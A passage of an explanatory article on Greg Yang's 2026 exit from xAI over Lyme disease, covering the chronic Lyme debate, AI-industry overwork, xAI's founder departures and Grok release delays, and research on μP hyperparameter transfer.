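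Some practitioners also use tests that nobody has properly validated. A hypothetical example shows why that matters when the main symptom is as common as fatigue. Suppose 1,000 tired people take a test, and it detects all 10 who have Lyme disease. If it also gives a false positive for 1% of the others, there are about 10 false positives, and about half of the positive results are right. If the false positive rate is 10%, there are 99 false positives, and only about one positive result in eleven is right. Business Insider's account does not name the tests Yang took, and outsiders have no basis for judging his diagnosis.

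### Lasting symptoms and "chronic Lyme disease"

Most people recover after a course of antibiotics, but some still feel tired, achy or unable to concentrate for months. The CDC calls this post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome, and its cause is unknown.

"Chronic Lyme disease" is a more controversial term. Stanford Medicine (2025) explains that some practitioners use it for continuing symptoms they attribute to a persistent infection. Mainstream medicine does not recognize the condition, because studies consistently find no evidence of the bacterium after appropriate antibiotic treatment. The disagreement is mostly about what happens after treatment, since doctors on both sides accept that an untreated infection can last and cause symptoms long after the bite.

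Patient groups dispute the mainstream view. The Bay Area Lyme Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes a 2018 report to Congress in which a federal working group on tick-borne disease wrote that the bacterium can establish a persistent infection "in the absence, and sometimes in spite of, antibiotic treatment". The passage covers infected mammals in general, and much of the evidence that the bacterium survives antibiotics comes from animals. In several placebo-controlled trials in people with continuing symptoms, longer courses of antibiotics brought little or no lasting benefit. These results are a good reason not to prescribe longer courses, but they do not explain why the patients are still ill.

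The dispute became more political in May 2026, when the US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced a plan to tackle Lyme disease. In *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science*, Cara (2026) welcomed the extra research money but criticized the plan for relying on the idea that Lyme routinely causes chronic infections that ordinary antibiotics cannot treat.

News reports used this terminology inconsistently for Yang's illness. The February 2026 report *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder* attributed his move to complications from "chronic Lyme disease", while Business Insider and Bloomberg Law wrote only of Lyme disease. The reporter may have added "chronic" because Yang said he had probably caught the infection long ago. An old infection that a doctor has only just found is different from one that supposedly survived treatment, and nothing in the quoted passages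 puts Yang on either side of the medical argument.

### Overwork as a trigger

Yang's explanation is that hard work weakened his immune system, which let an old infection cause symptoms. Research on other infections gives some general support to the first part of this explanation. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Sheldon Cohen and colleagues put drops containing respiratory viruses into the noses of healthy volunteers. About 27% of the least stressed volunteers developed colds, compared with about 47% of the most stressed. Because the researchers controlled exposure to the viruses, the difference cannot be due to stressed people meeting more sick people. However, they did not control who was stressed, and they measured psychological stress, not working hours.

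The second part also has a parallel in shingles. The virus that causes chickenpox stays in the body for life and can return decades later as shingles, especially in people with weak immune systems. Lyme disease comes from a bacterium that behaves differently, so the comparison shows only that the general idea is plausible. The 2018 report to Congress also notes that Lyme infection can persist in a mammal with a fully working immune system. The infection can therefore last without overwork or anything else that weakens immunity, but this doesn't show whether overwork can make its symptoms worse.

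Patients also struggle to work out from memory whether the overwork or the illness came first. An illness that develops slowly makes the same working week more tiring, so the patient may blame work for a problem that had already begun. Someone who works very long hours may also put off seeing a doctor, so the job can delay treatment without having caused the illness.

### Yang, Weng and Simo

In late July 2026, Yang's case became part of a wider argument about working hours when Lilian Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she had co-founded. Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* treated her exit as part of a pattern that included Yang and Simo. So did a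 Business Insider article, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized in *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (roughly, "Behind the AI race, workers' health becomes the new cost", 2026).

The three cases have less in common than that suggests.

| | Yang | Weng | Simo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Lyme disease | Frequent illness, no diagnosis given | POTS, which causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting |
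| Start | Symptoms from early 2025 | Worse over the seven months before July 2026 | 2019, before she joined OpenAI |
| Link with work, by their own account | Work weakened his immune system | Stress and workload were more than her health could bear | She put off tests and treatment to focus on work |
| Next step | Informal adviser | A job at OpenAI | Part-time adviser |

Weng blamed her workload directly. AFP's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026) reports that Simo had lived with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS) since 2019, so her illness cannot have started with her job at OpenAI. But work may have made it harder to treat. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quotes an April memo in which Simo wrote that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies for her entire time at the company. Yang's account is the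 most speculative of the three, because it depends on an infection he could not date and an effect on his immune system that nobody is publicly known to have measured.

There is better evidence that people at AI companies work very long hours. The Next Web reports that some Silicon Valley teams follow a "996" schedule, from 9am to 9pm six days a week, which comes to 72 hours. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described weeks-long pushes of more than 90 hours a week. That is nearly 13 hours a day without a day off. Neither figure is about xAI, and Yang's quoted remarks do not include his own hours.

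According to the Chinese summary, the Business Insider article argued that executives' exhaustion should make the industry rethink how it competes, but that companies were unlikely to slow down with trillions of dollars at stake. Both it and The Next Web observed that the people leaving tended to rank just below the chief executive, while the chief executives stayed. This may be because chief executives have more control over their time, or because there are far fewer of them to fall ill. The Business Insider article did mention one who had left, Tom Siebel of the software company C3.ai. He stepped down in 2025 after an autoimmune disease damaged his sight, then returned in May 2026 because he found the company's results unacceptable.

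Some saw reasons other than health in these exits. The day after Weng stepped down, OpenAI confirmed that it was rehiring her to work on using AI to build better AI. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) presents her move as an example of weak commitment. It argues that earlier founders had a reputation for putting up with a great deal before abandoning their companies and investors, while AI founders often seem to stay only until they have had enough. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion a year earlier. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that the leading companies hire from the same small pool of researchers and invest in one another, which makes it easier to switch.

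Weng's new job is compatible with her stated reason for leaving. She had wanted more predictable work with a narrower scope, and a researcher at a large company can have a demanding project without a founder's other duties. The charge of disloyalty fits Yang less well. He announced no new employer in the post, as Business Insider reported it, and he offered to keep helping xAI. The tighter founder-retention rules that Axios wanted investors to consider would do little to keep someone who was too tired to work.

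Yang blamed his symptoms partly on pushing himself too hard, but hoped that treatment would let him push harder still. People who cite him as a reason for the industry to slow down are going beyond what he said in his post.

The January post seems to be his latest widely reported statement about his health or xAI. In late July, The Next Web and the Chinese summary still relied on it to describe his condition and role. Neither reported whether he had recovered or was still advising the company, and his status at the end of 2026 is unclear.

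## 2026: what reports expected for xAI's models, and what happened

The Grok models are easier to follow than Yang's role after January, because xAI released them publicly and Musk often gave dates in advance. Any effect of Yang's exit on the models is hard to isolate, because in the ten weeks after his post xAI also got a new owner, reorganized its teams and lost every remaining founder except Musk.

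### Forecasts from January and February

Early reports said little about what the exit would mean for the models. One named Grok 5, the next major model, as the next deadline, but said only that the effect on the roadmap was "still being assessed", which is hardly a forecast because no outcome could have proved it wrong. Bloomberg Law led with Yang's diagnosis and his new role as an adviser rather than any consequence for Grok.

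Three weeks later, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within a day of each other, and reports made bolder predictions, mainly about money. Nolan wrote that the exits could complicate Musk's plan to sell SpaceX shares to the public, especially if more people left. Small (2026), in *Half of Elon Musk’s xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*, wrote that the sale could easily suffer if Grok could not keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also noted that the founders had ordinary reasons to leave, since they were about to receive a lot of money and investors were eager to fund new AI companies. The Decoder, in *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), was gloomier and saw no clear path forward for xAI without major progress, although the company had plenty of computing power.

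Nolan mentions Yang in half a sentence, attributing his exit to his health, and The Decoder only lists him among those who had already left. Neither article names a Grok model that his exit would delay or weaken.

A blog at penchan-co.pages.dev came closest to proposing a test. It argued that losing talent most hurts an AI company's ability to make its next model, so people should wait to see whether Grok 5 arrived on schedule and performed well before claiming either that Grok would suffer or that the exits did not matter. This test is sensible for the departure of half a founding team but less useful for Yang's exit alone, because Grok 5 could be late for many reasons unrelated to him.

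### Two models already behind schedule

On 20 January xAI had two models on its public roadmap, and it had already missed a date for each of them.

The first model expected was Grok 4.20, an update to the Grok 4.1 model of November 2025. *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025) appeared on 8 December, so the model was due by about 5 January. It was two weeks overdue when Yang stepped down, and xAI released it in February. An early version had already beaten its rivals in a simulated stock-trading contest before Musk gave the date, so xAI had presumably done most of the training while Yang still worked there full time.

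Grok 5 was the bigger promise. Musk first said it would arrive before the end of 2025, according to Reed's *Musk announces Grok 5, aims for AGI breakthrough by end of 2025*. He then moved it to early 2026, according to Winsome Marketing's *Elon Musk Delays Grok 5 to 2026, Claims It Might Achieve AGI*. These are minor sites, but a longer account from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) (roughly, "How strong can Grok 5 really be?"), also gives the later date, as the first quarter of 2026.

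According to 凤凰网, Musk said at an investment conference on 14 November 2025 that the model would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would work with text, images, video and audio. He put the chance that it would reach AGI at about 10%.

Musk's release dates had therefore begun to slip before Yang, Wu and Ba left, which weakens any argument that Yang's exit caused what came later. It doesn't rule out an effect from losing Yang's work, because his illness may already have been limiting what he could do. But Musk's release dates are often optimistic, so a missed one is weak evidence of problems inside the company.

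### The eleven founders who left

Yang's exit was one of eleven. The table lists them in order, with the dates as exact as the evidence allows.

| Founder | Left | Role or field | Stated reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Infrastructure | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Formerly an engineer at Google | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer | Started an investment firm |
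| Greg Yang | 20 January 2026 | Deep learning theory | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Foundation models and reasoning | Unclear |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Research and safety | To "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" |
| Toby Pohlen | Between 11 February and the end of March 2026 | – | – |
| Manuel Kroiss | Between 11 February and the end of March 2026 | – | – |
| Guodong Zhang | Early March 2026 | Image and video generation | – |
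| Zihang Dai | Early March 2026 | – | – |
| Ross Nordeen | Later in March 2026 | – | – |

Accounts differ on when Szegedy left. The table uses Nolan's date, February 2025. Nolan and Small both count five exits in the year to February 2026, which rules out a much earlier date but not a somewhat later one. Nolan includes Kosic among the five, although Kosic left in mid-2024. Nolan describes Babuschkin's new business as a venture capital firm and The Decoder describes it as an AI safety fund, though it could easily be both.

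The stated reasons don't explain much. Ba's phrase, a joke about neural network training, means roughly that he wanted time to think. In the same farewell post he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within twelve months, so he doesn't seem to have lost faith in the field. Wu thanked Musk for his support. People who hold shares in a company that is about to go public have good reason to be polite about it, so these posts aren't good evidence that all was well.

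Nolan mentions other possible causes, including reported tension inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development. Musk was also frustrated that the company's animated chatbot "companions" had not held users' attention as expected. Nothing connects either problem to Yang, whose stated reason for leaving was medical.

Two other exits, Wu's and Ba's, probably matter more for Grok than Yang's. Wu ran the work on foundation models, the large general models that everything else at xAI builds on, and reported directly to Musk. Ba led research. Judging by job descriptions alone, losing either of them seems more likely to delay the next model than losing Yang, a theorist who had been ill for a year.

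Babuschkin and Yang had both co-written the μTransfer paper, so if only one of them had left, the other could have covered for him. Babuschkin left five months before Yang's announcement, and when Yang stepped down, xAI lost the last founder who had worked on the paper.

### SpaceX takes over

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, 13 days after Yang's post, in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Later that month xAI laid off some staff and divided the rest into four development teams. In early March, around the time Zhang and Dai left, SpaceX and Musk's car company, Tesla, audited xAI.

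In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that a complete rebuild was under way (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Taken at face value, this means xAI's problems came from decisions made while Yang and the other founders were still there, not from their departures. It was also convenient for Musk to believe this, because he could then see the departures as part of the rebuild.

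The rebuilding continued in April, when Michael Nicolls, a senior executive at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president. In May the company laid off about ten more people and reorganized the Grok team again. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since the purchase, in addition to the founders. Some quit and others lost their jobs, so xAI must have thought it could do without some of the expertise it lost.

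Musk then bought expertise from outside. In April, SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. SpaceX chose to buy in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. The price was almost a quarter of the value SpaceX had put on xAI. Coding was a weak point for Grok, and Pearl cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff often used Claude, Anthropic's model, for programming.

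Around the time the purchase closed, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl cites an article in The Information based on five anonymous sources, so the wording may not be exact, but the remark is consistent with Musk's public post in March and with the purchase price. Cursor had also lost staff. After April, 45 people left, though it hired more than enough to replace them.

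The forecasts about the share sale were inaccurate. SpaceX went public on 12 June at a value of $1.77 trillion, in the largest offering to date. AI was central to its pitch, accounting for 93% of the $28.5 trillion market it hoped to serve. By then all eleven founders had left, Musk had publicly said xAI needed rebuilding, and Grok 4.5 was still a month away. SpaceX might have raised even more with the founders in place, but their exits didn't keep investors away.

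American companies that sell shares have to set out their main risks in the offering documents, and dependence on key staff is one of the most common. A general warning of this kind would therefore be poor evidence about the effect of Yang's departure. It would have to mention him, or the know-how behind Grok's training, to add anything.

### The models that came out

xAI kept releasing models throughout the upheaval. The table lists the main language models after Yang's announcement, with the comparisons that people made with rival models at the time.

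| Model | Release | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | "Opus-class", according to Musk |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol on an AI index |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.8 | Not released by 6 December 2026 | Worse than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Musk |
| Grok 5 | Not released by 7 December 2026 | – |

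Grok 4.5 was the most important of these, because it had a new base model, V9. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that V9 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then running Grok on X. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that V9 had finished training by early June, when xAI was aiming for a mid-June release. Grok 4.5 came out about three weeks after that target. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that xAI had trained it with Cursor and was selling it mainly for coding and other work that an AI system does on its own.

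Musk, assessing his own product, called it as good as Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper. The comparison for Grok 4.6 has slightly better support. The headline of iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) puts it level with an OpenAI model on an index, but Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, presents much the same comparison as a claim by the company. A single index also can't show how a model does on everyday work.

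If the index is right, Grok was close to at least one leading rival in the same week that Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff it had fallen behind. Both can be true because, according to Pearl, Musk complained that Grok was not the market leader, and a model can score well on tests while most customers use another.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 came out in September with improvements for long tasks. xAI kept the price per token the same, but the model used more tokens than Grok 4.6 on the same tasks, so it cost more to run.

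On 28 June, according to IANS, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI released one model a month in July, August and September, though it is not clear that each was trained from scratch. It released no new language model in October or November.

Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, writes that Musk described the next model, Grok 4.8, in September as having 2.5 trillion parameters and being trained on new software. In mid-November he spoke of a quiet release to some users of Grok Bot, xAI's AI assistant for workplaces, followed by one or two weeks of polishing. That period had passed by 6 December, when the only sign of a release date was a faint "9" in a teaser image, which some people took to mean 9 December. xAI had published no price or benchmark results, and Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) had found neither a week earlier.

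When asked, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, and he called the Anthropic model a masterpiece. This is more believable than his claims for Grok 4.5 because it went against his own interest.

Grok 5 had still not appeared on 7 December 2026, more than eight months after the end of the quarter for which Musk had promised it. 凤凰网 reports that in April, Musk said Colossus 2, the company's newest data centre, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he said xAI would train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, aiming to make the best AI engineer in the world. On 10 November he thought it might need another two or three months, which would mean January or February 2027.

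xAI released models at about the same rate after January 2026 as before, but the wait for a new whole-number version grew much longer. Grok-2 came nine months after the first Grok, Grok 3 six months after Grok-2, and Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 3. Seventeen months after Grok 4, xAI still had not released a Grok 5. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, though, and xAI could have called its V9 model Grok 5.

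### Could Yang's exit have caused the delays?

If losing Yang damaged Grok, the damage should have appeared mainly in pretraining, where his methods are most useful. Some large runs would have diverged, or finished with worse results than expected from tests on small models. AI companies rarely announce such failures, so the lack of reports of them at xAI is only weak evidence that none occurred.

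Musk gave other reasons why Grok 4.8 took so long. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that one was a rewrite of the company's software. xAI replaced JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, and SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with its own systems in C and C++, programming languages that give engineers close control over the hardware. The team also made large changes to the example answers used to train models after pretraining.

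The rewrite took six to eight months, according to 凤凰网, and covered both training and running the models. Engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and for SpaceX's Starship rocket took part. The new management chose to do the rewrite, expecting the new software to benefit later models. A job of that size is enough to explain a delay of several months without Yang's exit as a cause.

Grok 4.8's stage of training also makes Yang's exit less likely to be the main cause of the delay. By 10 November the model had finished pretraining and moved on to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Musk said its scores were rising but that he was not impressed with its current state. μTransfer is much less useful at that stage, so the weeks of delay after 10 November are especially hard to blame on Yang's absence.

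The rewrite and Yang's exit could be connected through μP. If xAI was still using it, engineers writing the new training software had to reimplement its rules, with the right multipliers and learning rates for each type of layer. Yang and his colleagues warned in 2022 that this is easy to get wrong. He would have been an obvious person to check the work, and as an informal adviser he may or may not have done so. This is speculation, and no report describes such an error at xAI.

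### How much bigger the new models were

Yang's theory is most useful when a company trains a model much wider than any it has trained before. Musk's figures allow a rough check of whether xAI was doing that. If a model's depth and number of parallel subnetworks stay the same, its parameter count grows with the square of its width. Doubling the parameters then makes the model only about 1.4 times as wide, and under μP the Adam learning rate for the hidden weights falls by the same factor.

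| Model | Parameters, in trillions | Width relative to Grok 4 | Hidden learning rate relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Smaller candidate for Grok 5 | 6 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Larger candidate for Grok 5 | 10 | 1.83 | 0.55 |

On these figures, neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.8 was larger than the model xAI had already trained while Yang was there. Their results are therefore a poor test of the effect of losing Yang's expertise. xAI could succeed with them by staying within a range of sizes it already knew, and any trouble with them is unlikely to come from not knowing how to scale up.

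Only the two candidates for Grok 5 went beyond that range, and even for the larger one the width correction is less than a factor of two. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, but over a 32-fold range of widths. A team that still had Grok 4's settings could probably find a correction factor of less than two with a few test runs.

The calculation is crude, because companies also make models bigger by adding layers or subnetworks. That would make the change in width even smaller, but would introduce other changes for which μP has no firm rule. New data, longer training and new software can also change the best settings. An experienced person's judgment might be worth a lot in these areas, but Yang's published theory covered them least, so his advantage over other experienced engineers would have been smaller there.

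### Computing power and the other exits

More computing power should have made up for some of the lost expertise, because extra chips let a company try more settings and recover sooner from a failed run. xAI had enough chips to share. According to a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator, cited by 凤凰网, Colossus 2 was supplying computing power to Anthropic under agreements for about 325,000 Nvidia chips while it also trained Grok 5. Colossus had about 200,000 chips in total when xAI trained Grok 3.

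The delay to Grok 5 seems more likely to have come from a shortage of something chips could not replace, such as working software, good data or skilled people, than from this deal, which gave a competitor chips that xAI could have used. A company with too few chips for its most important model would probably not rent out so many unless it badly needed the money. A shortage of skilled people would be consistent with a general loss of expertise, but it would not show that Yang's exit in particular caused the delay, since he was one of more than 60 founders, researchers and engineers to leave.

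That number is the main obstacle to any firm conclusion. To measure the effect of Yang's exit, we would want a period after it in which little else changed. But Wu left less than three weeks after Yang's announcement, and SpaceX bought the company between the two events. The only model to come out soon afterwards was Grok 4.20, which was already late.

The later coverage doesn't help separate the causes either. EconoTimes, Schock and Pearl all discuss what was wrong with Grok or why it was late, and none mentions Yang. Reporters may have forgotten about him by the autumn. But if xAI's staff had been blaming problems on his absence, it is a little surprising that this didn't come out through any of the many former employees who talked to the press.

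The delay of Grok 4.8 has a good explanation unrelated to Yang's exit, and the delay of Grok 5 has several, including a plan that kept getting more ambitious. His exit may have added to the Grok 5 delay, but probably not much. Grok 5 could still provide some evidence of how much his loss mattered. If it comes out in early 2027 and performs well, xAI will have trained its largest model without Yang on the staff, and the loss cannot have been crippling. Poor performance would be weaker evidence that the loss mattered, because dozens of other departures, new software and a change of owner could also explain it.

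## 2023 to 2026: how far others could supply the expertise

After Yang left in January 2026, xAI could still use everything he had published. Other companies had been training language models with his methods since 2023 without employing him. How much expertise xAI lost therefore depends partly on how well the published methods work in new cases and how many other people can fix them when they fail.

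### μP outside xAI

The best-known model with a possible link to μP is OpenAI's GPT-4. In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some of the model's results from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it did not explain how it had chosen the settings. Blake and colleagues noticed that the μTransfer paper is in the report's reference list but is never cited in the text. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Yang's reported acknowledgment that OpenAI used the method, and OpenAI staff had co-written the μTransfer paper.

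In an April 2026 interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Berkeley theorist Jamie Simon said that μTransfer was used a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that, in many forms, it is now part of how people think about making models bigger. Simon led the writing of the 2023 spectral paper with Yang, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral judge of its importance.

Developers of open models have been more explicit. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list several language models whose published recipes use variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. They also mention that Meta tuned Llama 4 with MetaP, an internal technique they think is probably similar.

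A more recent example is the video model *Summer-22B* (2026). Its developers combined μP with an unusual rule that keeps the weights on a sphere, and checked that the best learning rates still transferred between models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters. They also cut the learning rate in the middle transformer layers to a tenth of the μP value to make training more stable. If the model's name refers to 22 billion parameters, they tested transfer only up to about a twentieth of its size. Still, they adapted the method to their design and got it to work.

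### Instructions anyone can follow

The 2024 guide by EleutherAI and Cerebras reduces μP for transformers to a table with seven rows, only five of which differ from the standard parametrization. It includes a working example in nanoGPT, a small and widely used program for training language models. The team found it simpler to change a few lines in existing training software than to adopt Microsoft's original library, which is hard to fit into a large codebase.

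The guide also includes a full test of transfer, for use after the ten-step check described earlier. An engineer trains two-layer models at four widths, with three random starts each, on 33 million tokens, and checks whether the best learning rate is the same at every width. A smaller version uses the works of Shakespeare and runs overnight on a laptop. A company can find many mistakes in its implementation this way with little computing power, although tests this small will miss problems that appear only in large models or long runs.

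Some of the advice comes from experience, not theory. The copy of *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* (2024) published by the chip company Cerebras warns that settings tuned on a small model transfer badly to a large one if the small model's training batches are too small. It recommends tuning again after any change to the architecture or training procedure, even a new vocabulary size or learning rate schedule. An ordinary engineer can do this by repeating the search on a small model, but working out new scaling rules for a changed architecture is harder.

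The guide's most impressive example is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its developers at Cerebras first tested their training recipe on a 111-million-parameter model. The larger model then performed about as well as contemporary 7-billion-parameter models while using 3.3 times less compute. μP was only part of the recipe, so the comparison doesn't show how much μP contributed.

### Other ways to get the same result

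μP is also not the only parametrization that allows transfer. Katie Everett and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), for which they trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that good settings could transfer under all four parametrizations they tried, as long as each layer's learning rate scaled correctly with width. As Kosson and colleagues summarize the result, the standard parametrization with separate learning rates for each layer works as well as μP or better, without μP's special treatment of the output layer and attention.

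The apparent contradiction between this result and Yang's argument that only μP would work arises because the two teams meant different things by "standard". Yang compared μP with a version that uses one learning rate throughout the network. Everett's team let each layer's rate scale separately, which is much of what μP does. A company can therefore get most of the benefit without adopting the whole scheme or the theory behind it.

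In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) removed μP's changes in various combinations. They found that with AdamW, the version of Adam that most language model developers use, nearly all of μP's advantage came from a higher learning rate for the word embeddings. Under the standard parametrization, the rate that suits the other layers is too low for the embeddings, which makes training unstable. Raising the embedding rate in proportion to the model's width, to match μP, made training much smoother and improved hyperparameter transfer.

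Blake and colleagues had reached a slightly different conclusion about the embedding layer. In their tests, its best learning rate did not transfer well under μP, and they got better results by dividing the rate by the square root of the factor by which the width increased. The table shows the result of each rule for the earlier example, in which an engineer tunes a learning rate of 0.006 at width 256 and moves to width 4,096.

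| Rule | Embedding learning rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| One lower rate for every layer | 0.000375 |
| Blake and colleagues' rule | 0.0015 |
| μP | 0.006 |

Both teams recommend a much higher rate than the one in the first row, but their recommendations differ by a factor of four. Blake and colleagues offered no theoretical reason for their rule. A company could find out which embedding rate suits its own models by trying a few at several widths, which would probably be quicker than waiting for a theorist to explain the difference.

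Their rule is part of u-μP, a version of μP designed to be easier to use. It adds fixed scaling factors throughout the network so that weights, internal values and gradients start with a typical size of 1. Values near that size fit within the small range of 8-bit numbers, which computers process faster. In the GPT-3 experiment, even a 16-bit format had turned some gradients into zeros. With u-μP, Blake and colleagues could do about 70% of the matrix multiplication in a transformer block in 8 bits.

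u-μP also makes tuning simpler. A search under ordinary μP usually takes a few hundred runs, because the best value of one setting depends on the others. Under u-μP the settings depend less on one another, so an engineer can tune them one at a time, and tuning the learning rate alone gives nearly the best result. The work came from two companies, Graphcore and Aleph Alpha, and one author had moved to Cohere by publication, so expertise in μP was evidently available on the job market.

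### Weight decay and long training runs

Kosson and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, challenged the explanation of why μP works. They started from a known problem with weight decay. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, a step multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. μP lowers $\eta$ for hidden weights as the network gets wider, so it also weakens their decay. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) had reported that, with this version, the best learning rate did not transfer from the smallest model to larger ones.

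The usual remedy is **independent weight decay**, which raises $\lambda$ by the same factor that μP uses to lower $\eta$, keeping their product constant. Kosson and colleagues asked why this helps. After enough training, updates grow the weights as much as decay shrinks them, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. The table shows what happens to a hidden layer when a network gets 16 times as wide.

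| | Small model | 16 times wider, PyTorch's decay | 16 times wider, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $\eta$ | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Under μP, relative updates should be four times smaller in the wider network, because coordinated updates add up faster than random weights as the width grows. PyTorch's decay therefore follows the theory. Independent decay departs from it but gives better transfer, which Kosson and colleagues confirmed by training Llama-style models with up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

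They found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. The weights are random at first, but later they consist mostly of accumulated past updates, so they are about as well aligned with the layer's inputs as a new update is. The updates also become less aligned with the inputs, because each one combines the gradients of about a million tokens. Each token's own contribution strongly affects the layer's response to that token, while the other tokens' contributions act more like noise.

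If the tokens in a batch are unrelated, the combined noise from the other tokens is roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$ times a given token's own effect, where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $n$ is the width. With 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048, the ratio is about 23. The noise would disappear in the infinite-width limit, where the batch stays fixed while the width grows, which is one way the theory's limit differs from real training runs.

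On this account, μP with independent weight decay mainly helps by keeping the first updates small. Engineers already do something similar with **warmup**, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. To test the explanation, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's learning rate scaling and tried other warmups. Steady increases over the first 10% and the first 50% of training both gave poor transfer. Adding an exponential increase, starting from a sixteenth of the usual rate for a network 16 times as wide, gave good transfer, but this warmup sometimes needed tuning and was a little less stable than μP at high learning rates.

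This changes the explanation more than the method, and Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent weight decay a good practical choice. But a team that followed only the 2022 paper and kept PyTorch's default weight decay could get poor transfer in a long run without knowing why. A team that had also read the later papers would know what to change. xAI could therefore find this problem without Yang, as long as someone there kept up with the research.

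The result may also depend on the kind of model. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, from October 2026, reports that weight decay affected results by at most 0.4% and was not needed for transfer. It tested models that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The models in its optimizer tests were no wider than 1,024, so the finding may not apply to models the size of Grok.

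### What theorists have proved

Hayou's 2025 proof of learning rate transfer shows that, for a fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate for a linear network under μP approaches a nonzero constant as the network gets wider. Under the standard and neural tangent kernel parametrizations, the best learning rate keeps shifting with width.

A very small example shows the idea. Take a linear network with one input, one output and $n$ hidden units, where the input is 1 and the correct answer is also 1. Start the input weights $u_i$ as Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and the output weights at zero, so the first estimate is 0. To reduce half the squared error, one step of gradient descent at μP's output learning rate, $\eta/n$, changes each output weight to $\eta u_i/n$. The input weights do not move yet, because the output weights were zero. The new estimate is

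$$\eta \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2.$$

The average of the squares is close to 1, so the best $\eta$ is too. It typically differs from 1 by about 14% at width 100 and 1.4% at width 10,000. With a learning rate of $\eta$ instead of $\eta/n$, the estimate would be $n$ times as large, and the best rate would fall in proportion to $1/n$.

Hayou's proof covers more layers and steps but does not address the problem Kosson and colleagues found, which appears in long runs with large batches. The proof is useful to theorists, but an engineer who already relied on transfer would have had little reason to change anything because of it.

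### Depth and the length of training

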